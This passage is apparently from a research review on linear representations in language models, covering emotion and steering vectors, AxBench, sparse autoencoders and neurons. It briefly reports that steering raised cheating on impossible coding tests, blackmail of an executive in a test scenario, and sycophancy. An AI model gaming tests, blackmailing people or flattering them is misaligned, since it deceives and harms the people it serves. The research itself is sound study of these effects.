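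Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. To build each vector, the researchers averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the directions in which activations vary most on neutral text.

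In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and each activity received an Elo rating, as in chess, based on those choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one.

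They repeated this with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's reading had correlated with the model's preferences in ordinary runs, the more adding its vector changed those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. This is better evidence than a single successful intervention, because the readings predicted both the direction and the relative size of many effects.

Another experiment used coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to 10%.

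Behaviour did not always change steadily as steering strength increased. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive over an affair, the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of 0.025 and then reduced it. With much stronger steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten the executive with. The representation of anger may well have kept growing while the behaviour changed, so an uneven change in behaviour is not by itself evidence of a non-linear feature. As a side effect, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

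The basic results extend to other models. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, and 9 of 11 checks passed, although the model's behaviour under steering differed notably from the original. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reported changes in the expected direction in all nine models tested, the largest with 3 billion parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), all three blinded raters recognised the effect of steering between joy and anger, but while the joyful text stayed fluent, the angry text became garbled profanity.

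### Five hundred concepts

Researchers chose emotions and sentiment, which are common in text, because they expected to find directions for them. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts from a long, automatically labelled list, using Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They had 144 example texts per concept and chose the steering strength separately for each concept.

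An AI judge gave each steered response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which also runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any of the three scores is 0.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
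| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.239 means at most 24% of responses avoided a zero in every category. The models could often express these concepts when prompted to, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most failures. Stronger pushes also made the models worse at following instructions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a similar limit with vectors for mathematical concepts, which made a model write about the concept only within a narrow range of strengths.

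The three directions detected concepts almost equally well but differed greatly in how well they steered the model. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap between the difference of averages and logistic regression for truth. The trained direction scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages, although both are single vectors added in the same way. So for many concepts that one vector steers badly, there must be another single vector that steers them better.

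Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, and they had scored only 0.165 in AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and name the directions, and found that the same kind of dictionary then steered nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning.

AxBench covers far more than one concept, but its list of concepts isn't neutral. Wu and colleagues drew them from descriptions of directions that sparse autoencoders had already found in Gemma, so a concept that the model stores only in a non-linear form would be less likely to appear. They also note that the list is skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens and misses more abstract ones.

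### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering that works on average can have the opposite effect on some inputs. Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each input separately in 40 datasets, most of them about the views and personality a model expresses. Every question had two answers, usually labelled A and B. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how much the model preferred the target answer at each strength, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means steering worked as intended.

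The slopes varied widely, and in several datasets almost half were negative. Whether the target answer was labelled A or B explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels, so they should have cancelled out of the steering vector, but the models were still easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

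Datasets that steered well in Llama tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked on the original prompts also tended to work when Tan and colleagues added instructions to behave differently, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These results give some support to global linearity where steering works at all, but the effects were weaker on average than with the original prompts, and some vectors failed.

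More recent results are also uneven. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models admit in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. Steering reliably increased these admissions only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. Its rate of admission rose by 0.26 on one set of questions but by 0.10 and 0.07 on two others.

Raj also limited how much a push could lower accuracy on three general benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the pushes that had passed during selection both worked and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some of these pushes still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.

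### Why some concepts steer poorly

A behaviour may resist steering because the model represents it non-linearly, because the data give a poor estimate of its direction, or because the model treats it as several separate things. Tan and colleagues raised all three possibilities but did not test which of them applied.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studies steering on 36 similar datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation.

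Linear features can produce the same pattern. Suppose a dataset on "survival instinct" mixes questions about being shut down with questions about being retrained, and the model has a separate direction for each. If the two directions are perpendicular and the two kinds of question are equally common, the average contains half of each direction. Adding it gives every question only half the intended push, plus an equally large push in the direction meant for the other kind of question. The individual differences also disagree in this case, because the label covers two linear features. Noisy examples would make them disagree too.

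*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the gap between positive and negative activations did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours. This is compatible with Braun, because two groups with a large gap between them can still be poorly separated if the activations within each group are even more spread out.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a different predictor of steering's effect. Billa applied the model's final step, which turns the last activation into scores for the next token, to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct token scored highest. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest count at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. The correlation was only 0.18, and not statistically significant, across more varied tasks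 with different formats.

Billa calls a concept non-linearly encoded when a small neural network can recover the answer but the model's final step cannot. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the neural network was right 100% of the time and the final step 28%. But the final step is one fixed set of weighted sums, so a different linear probe might do much better. Billa acknowledges that the method measures how well a concept aligns with the output, not whether any linear probe could read it. A feature can be linear at a middle layer and still fail to steer the model because its direction doesn't lead to the right tokens.

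*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a more geometric explanation. It proposes that each input has an axis along which a concept gets stronger, and a plane perpendicular to that axis in which only some angles favour the concept. The same vector could then help with one input and fail with another that looks similar. The explanation assumes that each input has its own axis and plane.

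AxBench gives the clearest evidence on any of these explanations. Training a better direction greatly improved steering on the same concepts, so poorly estimated directions account for a good part of the failures there. Researchers could test the other explanations on the datasets of Tan and colleagues. If a label covers several linear features, splitting its examples into groups should give vectors that each steer reliably. If the feature is non-linear, even the best single vector should fail on some inputs, while a push that depends on the starting activation, such as one that follows a curve, should succeed. Until someone makes these comparisons, poor steering is only weak evidence that a feature is non-linear.

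### Why a successful push can mislead

Steering can also work for a different reason than the researchers assume. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. The vector for "expected" should now favour whichever letter stands for "expected" if it encodes that meaning, but should still favour C if it encodes the letter.

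On this dataset, the effect mostly followed the letters. With the original letter assignments, steering shifted the models' preference by 4.63 on the study's scale. After one reassignment, the shift towards the old letters was 3.00, and the shift towards the intended meanings was −0.33. The letters had the larger effect in all five reassignments. The effect also carried over to X, Y and Z, with Z taking the place of C. On another dataset about social norms, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem doesn't affect every vector.

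A vector can also change the intended concept without matching the model's own direction for it. In the earlier example with "cat" and "happy", the representation vector for "happy" is (1, 1), and the probe vector is (0, 1). Adding (1, 1), (0, 1) or (−3, 1) raises the happy-strength by exactly 1, but (1, 1) doesn't change the cat-strength, while (0, 1) lowers it by 1 and (−3, 1) lowers it by 4. Measuring only happiness wouldn't distinguish them. Braun found a related pattern in practice when seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar success.

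The same ambiguity affects multi-dimensional features. Suppose a model stores the compass bearing "east" as a point on a circle of radius 1. Adding a "north" vector of length 1 turns the bearing to north-east, and adding three times as much turns it to about 18 degrees from north. The bearing moves steadily in the expected direction, so "north" passes the steering test. The main warning sign is that, after the larger addition, the activation is more than three times as far from the centre as any bearing the model normally stores.

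A direction that reliably changes a behaviour may not be what normally causes it. *Social Priors* (2026) studied models that had been trained on descriptions of AI users, which changed how much they trusted and cooperated with others. The models' activations differed along six emotion directions, and steering strongly along them changed how much the models gave away, but the study concluded that they did not explain the effect of the training.

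Lee and colleagues point out that many papers assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify using steering vectors, so counting those papers' results as evidence for the hypothesis is somewhat circular. Such a paper tests the hypothesis only if its experiment could have revealed another kind of representation, for example by trying more dimensions, checking for side effects or steering on very different inputs.

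## Millions of directions found by sparse autoencoders, and what they leave out

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept a researcher has chosen, so they can confirm only the linear features that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone, and researchers then work out what each direction responds to. Most claims that language models contain thousands or millions of linear features come from this method.

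### Learning a dictionary of directions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains why sparse autoencoders should be able to find a model's features. Superposition works only if each feature is rarely active, so an activation should be the sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Searching for directions that can rebuild activations in this way might therefore recover the features.

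In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They ran text through the model and saved the activations $x$ from a middle layer. The autoencoder then learned two vectors and a constant for each entry in its dictionary. Researchers call these entries *latents*. The encoder vector $e_i$ and the constant $c_i$ determine how active latent $i$ is:

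$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle e_i, x\rangle + c_i)$$

The decoder vector $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of all active latents, plus a fixed vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

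The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so the autoencoder learns to use few latents at a time, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Many newer designs, known as TopK, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

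A sparse autoencoder returns directions whatever the activations contain. Suppose a model stores a compass bearing on a circle. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, with only one active at a time, can rebuild the circle with an average squared error of about 2%. Each would have an accurate description, such as "roughly north". If the activations held the onion code from the small recurrent networks, one latent would represent the symbol "A", and its strength would vary with the symbol's position. A researcher who read the descriptions one by one would miss both the circle and the code. A latent also can't respond to the exclusive-or in the square of French texts and questions, because it is a weighted sum with negative values replaced by zero.

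### From four thousand latents to 34 million

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) started small in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They worked at Anthropic on a transformer with a single layer, and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were "dead" | Latents still in use |
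|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A few of these latents may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average.

In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of sparse autoencoders for the layers of its Gemma 2 models, and another group released a similar collection for Llama 3.1.

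Researchers choose these sizes before training, so we can't read them as counts of linear features. The relevant number is how many latents correspond to something the model represents, and some clearly do. One latent in the largest Claude dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and it responded to pictures of the bridge although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

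Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs, but not on the same spelling mistake in an English sentence. Holding this latent at a high value made the model output an error message for correct code. Holding it at a strongly negative value made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. A third latent responds to functions that perform addition, even by calling another function. Activating it on code that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3.

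These are good examples of linear features that nobody had labelled in advance. But the researchers chose some of them because they were easy to interpret, so the examples don't show what a typical latent is like.

### Scoring a description

Dictionaries are too large for people to read, so researchers usually have one language model describe a latent from texts that activate it. A second model uses only the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent.

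In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored descriptions of latents in dictionaries of about 32,000. They used 100 texts that activated each latent and 100 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the descriptions below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. The share of latents that count as interpretable depends on the cutoff one chooses.

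Templeton and colleagues scored 100 random latents in a similar way and found them more interpretable on average than 100 random neurons. They also had a model rate how well a description fitted the text where a latent was active. For the four latents they examined in detail, the description fitted when the latent was strongly active but was less reliable when it was weakly active. For example, the bridge latent was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks.

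Misses, where the concept is present but the latent is inactive, are harder to check for. In its July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic tried having Claude pick out relevant passages from ordinary text, then checked whether the latents were active on them. The results suggested that the short descriptions of the latents were imperfect and that several latents can together represent a broad topic. If so, one feature may account for several latents in the count.

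### Autoencoders for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on what a model has learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and random networks and scored 100 latents from each.

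In many settings, the scores were similar, so many latents in a random network have accurate descriptions even though the network can't have learned any concepts. The scores fell almost to chance only in a separate control, where each token's input vector was new random noise every time the token appeared.

One explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure and a random network largely preserves it. If an input is a sum of feature vectors, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives another such sum with the same strengths:

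$$W\sum_i z_i a_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W a_i)$$

A word like "lion" starts as its own vector, which a random matrix always maps to the same new vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a "lion" latent even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random layers with non-linear steps make their inputs look sparser.

Such a latent meets the formula's definition of a linear feature, but it is not evidence that training favours linear codes. A count of interpretable latents in a trained model includes an unknown number of these.

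Heap and colleagues do not claim that the latents from trained models are meaningless. They measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also clearer for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for their one-layer transformer. The code-error latent in Claude is also hard to explain as a by-product of the input, because the same misspelling activates it in code but not in English.

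### Dictionaries with random directions

Another control keeps the trained model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal training with three restricted versions, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder vectors stayed random, so each latent's activation depended on a random weighted sum. The third and mildest version let the directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

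The columns below show results for normal training and for each restriction. The rows differ in design and number of active latents, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Normal | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Score of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
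| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The result in the third row weakens the usual tests the most, because a single latent with a random direction detected concepts such as sentiment or a person's profession as well as a normally trained one did. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

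The other rows are less damaging than they look. The directions that had to stay "near random" could still learn a lot. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times the chance level. With fully random directions, the share of unexplained variance rose from 15% to 42%. The score for changing facts averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. Above that baseline, the fully random directions gained at most about half as much as the trained ones.

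Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. Their results do less to weaken evidence about particular latents, such as the effects of the code-error latent.

They also tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of the right size. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can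 therefore miss most of the right directions and return mostly wrong ones, even when the data is entirely linear.

### Different starting points, different latents

Training starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it with a different seed and see whether the same latents appear again. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two such runs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Two dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. Two trained on Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run.

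Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some had good ones. One run contained a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose description scored 0.87, and the other run had no similar latent. A single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable directions that another would find.

Part of the instability comes from the autoencoders' design. Autoencoders with the penalty in the loss function agreed with each other more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier researchers had found agreement above 90% with such designs and smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible latents.

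In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents fail to reappear from one training run to another. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and the average latent reappeared about 75% of the time. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

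The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but as a group they spanned much the same subspace each time, so they weren't random noise. If a group of activations fills a plane, for example, two runs can describe the plane with different pairs of directions and reconstruct the activations equally well.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such instability is natural if features are curved, because different sets of latents can cover the same curve or surface. Curvature can't be the whole explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern with artificial data whose features were all linear but confined to a low-dimensional subspace. A simple circle would not produce the instability under the usual matching rule. If each run places four or more evenly spaced latents on the circle, every latent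 is within 45 degrees of one from the other run. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.71, which still counts as a match. Curved features would need to bend through more dimensions to cause the observed instability.

### Latents that split and combine

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest Claude dictionary, one latent responded to San Francisco. In the corresponding part, the next dictionary had two latents and the largest had eleven, each responding to something more specific.

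In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, one at a time. Some reduced the reconstruction error because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased it because the smaller dictionary already had a similar latent, so the reconstruction included the same information twice. Larger dictionaries therefore contain both latents with new information and finer versions of latents in smaller dictionaries.

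Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one and seemed to combine them. To break such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others.

Learning such combinations can lower the loss even when the underlying features are independent. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. With one latent for each, the latent activations sum to 2. A single "blue square" latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary may learn nine latents for the combinations instead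 of six for the features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that a larger dictionary won't simply converge on the model's basic features, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task. The latents that added information support the view that models contain many more linear features than a small dictionary shows. But a million latents could come from combinations of far fewer features, or from a multi-dimensional feature that a larger dictionary divides into smaller pieces.

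### How much the reconstructions miss

The dictionaries also leave part of every activation unexplained. The three Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the best result in the comparison with random directions left 15%.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a curve to the error of dictionaries of different sizes, and the best fit leveled off above zero. Gao's group suspected that activations contain some denser structure, possibly just random noise, that doesn't break down into a few directions.

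Researchers test whether the missing part matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction during a run and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. According to Engels and colleagues, an early test found that reconstruction errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. The difference disappeared when later tests compared the errors with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. The errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as changes in directions the model normally uses, so they are unlikely to be just noise.

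Sparse autoencoders can leave a large error even when every feature is linear, so unexplained variance is not by itself evidence of non-linear features. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, which had only linear features, the autoencoders left about 30% of the variance unexplained. Interference was probably worse in those data than in a language model, because they represented 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

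A good reconstruction is not evidence against non-linear features either. Twelve latents can rebuild the compass circle almost perfectly, and the directions for the symbols can rebuild an onion code. Explained variance mainly measures whether a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild an activation, not whether the model uses those directions as separate, scalable features.

### Dividing the error in two

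Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error consists of. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, calculated each error $x - \hat{x}$, and fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the activation:

$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x-\hat{x}-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

A missing linear feature should show up in the first part of the error, which a linear map can predict from the activation. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature with representation vector $a$ and strength $z$. The error then contains $za$. If a probe vector $p$ can read $z$ from the activation, the map can multiply that reading by $a$ to predict $za$ exactly.

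The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, often about half, depending on the layer and the dictionary. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly the same across a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active latents didn't change.

When the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part, it left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer linear features that a larger dictionary would learn than the linear error does. They suggest that some of it may consist of nonlinear transformations of linear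 features, which sparse autoencoders might never capture.

The differences between the two new autoencoders are small, however, and "nonlinear error" does not have to come from non-linear features. The autoencoder is itself non-linear, since each latent switches on and off at a threshold, so its mistakes can end up in the nonlinear error. The limit on how many latents can be active at once also seems to matter, because the nonlinear error fell when that limit was raised. Engels and colleagues also tried a better procedure for choosing which latents to use. It reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor selection of latents is probably not the main cause.

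Superposition creates another problem for this division, because a linear map can't read out an unlimited number of features separately. Suppose missing linear features make up 20% of an activation's variance, are uncorrelated with the other features, and are spread evenly over the same dimensions. The best linear map then just multiplies the activation by 0.2, which explains only 20% of the error's variance. The other 80% would count as nonlinear error, although every feature is linear. The actual maps often did better than this, which suggests that some of the missing features lie in directions the dictionary covers poorly. Rare linear features could still make up much of the error that the maps didn't predict.

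### Rare features or a different kind of structure

Chris Olah argued in 2024 that most of what is missing may be such features. By Olah's count, the largest Claude dictionary had found about 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also has information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model might have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter because they might be too rare for any practical autoencoder to find. There could also be huge numbers of features that each help the model recall one memorised text.

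The Claude dictionaries give this argument some support. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Across words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

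But the lack of a latent for something does not prove that the autoencoder missed a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together are enough to identify New York City. A model could also identify a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its neighbourhood and the words in its name. Olah's estimate assumes that the model has a separate direction for most things it has learned about, but the San Francisco example shows only that it has learned about them.

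A rough calculation suggests that features too rare to appear in a dictionary could explain much of its error. Suppose feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common feature is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Many things people count follow this law, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may explain their frequency results. If a dictionary contains the 12 million most common features but the model has 1.2 billion, the missing ones would make up about 21% of the features active on an average token. If all features are about equally strong and nearly perpendicular, the missing ones would also account for about 21% of the activation's variance, which is close to the share that real dictionaries leave unexplained.

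The same calculation predicts that each tenfold increase in dictionary size will recover about another 11% of the variance, until all the features have been found. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, but the nonlinear error stays nearly constant, which doesn't fit this prediction well. The nonlinear error could stay nearly constant if the remaining features were far rarer than any the tested dictionaries could learn, or if that part of the activation did not consist of separate linear features.

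Researchers could help to separate these explanations by training a dictionary on text where rare concepts are common, such as text full of San Francisco coffee shops and intersections. If the model has linear features for these places, new latents should appear, the error on such text should fall, and changing a latent should change the model's output about one shop but not the others. This would also settle whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or only in the autoencoder's, which Templeton and colleagues left open. If dictionaries trained this way kept leaving the same error, rare linear features would become a less convincing explanation for it.

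Researchers could also train probes on the reconstruction error. If a linear probe can recover the name of a coffee shop from the error, the dictionary has missed linear information. If only a non-linear probe succeeds on a large set of examples, and control tasks show that it isn't memorising the answers, this would suggest features that are non-linear in sense (c). A third test is to rebuild the error with curves or small subspaces and compare the result with that from a larger set of ordinary directions with the same number of adjustable parameters.

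These tests examine only what the dictionaries leave out. Multi-dimensional features may lie mostly in the part that the dictionaries reconstruct well, and finding them there requires studying groups of latents together.

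## Individual neurons in large models

The directions found by probes and sparse autoencoders partly reflect researchers' choices, because probes need labels and sparse autoencoders need training. Neurons are already part of the language model, and each has its own direction. Several studies from late 2026 report that most neurons in large models have a clear meaning, contrary to what much of the field had believed. If they are right, models contain a great many meaningful directions that no sparse autoencoder created, but one of the main reasons to expect millions more is weaker.

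### What the architecture guarantees

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The neurons in these studies are the hidden units of the feed-forward part. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its current activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. If $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for the incoming vector $x$, and $w_i$ is its fixed vector, the feed-forward part as a whole adds

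$$\sum_i h_i(x)\, w_i$$

This is the formula for linear representation again, with one feature per neuron. It holds for any weights, including random ones, so the fact that neurons write along fixed directions is not a discovery about language models. Researchers have to find out whether $h_i$ tracks anything meaningful and whether the model uses it.

Neurons don't read their input linearly. In many current models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, passes one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the two results:

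$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)\,\langle u_i, x\rangle$$

The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's *poles*, and the two poles can respond to different texts.

The multiplication also lets a neuron extract features that are non-linear in sense (c). Suppose one weighted sum indicates whether the text is French ($x = \pm1$) and the other indicates whether it is a question ($y = \pm1$). The neuron's output is then $h = y\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$, and the weighted sum $2h - 0.46y$ gives the product $xy$, which determines the exclusive-or. So a neuron with a clear meaning is not evidence that the information was linear in the neuron's input.

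### Why researchers turned away from neurons

In the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, Bricken and colleagues judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. They had scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure that same year, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Cammarata, who started the project.

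*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and found that many neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. In some of those layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated. But many neurons elsewhere were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is superposition. A network with more features than neurons has to spread features over several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing.

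Many papers still start from this view. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description often blurs several unrelated patterns that activate the same neuron. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) scored units on how accurately they rebuild the model's representations and on a mathematical property called stability. Its theory requires any unit with a single meaning to be stable. Neurons scored 100% for accuracy but 0.5% for stability, while learned features scored 48.8% for accuracy and 68.2% for stability. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also found low stability in neurons, and reported that more stable units tend to have clearer single meanings. But that correlation comes from 40 combinations of datasets, models and sparse autoencoders, so it does not directly test what neurons mean.

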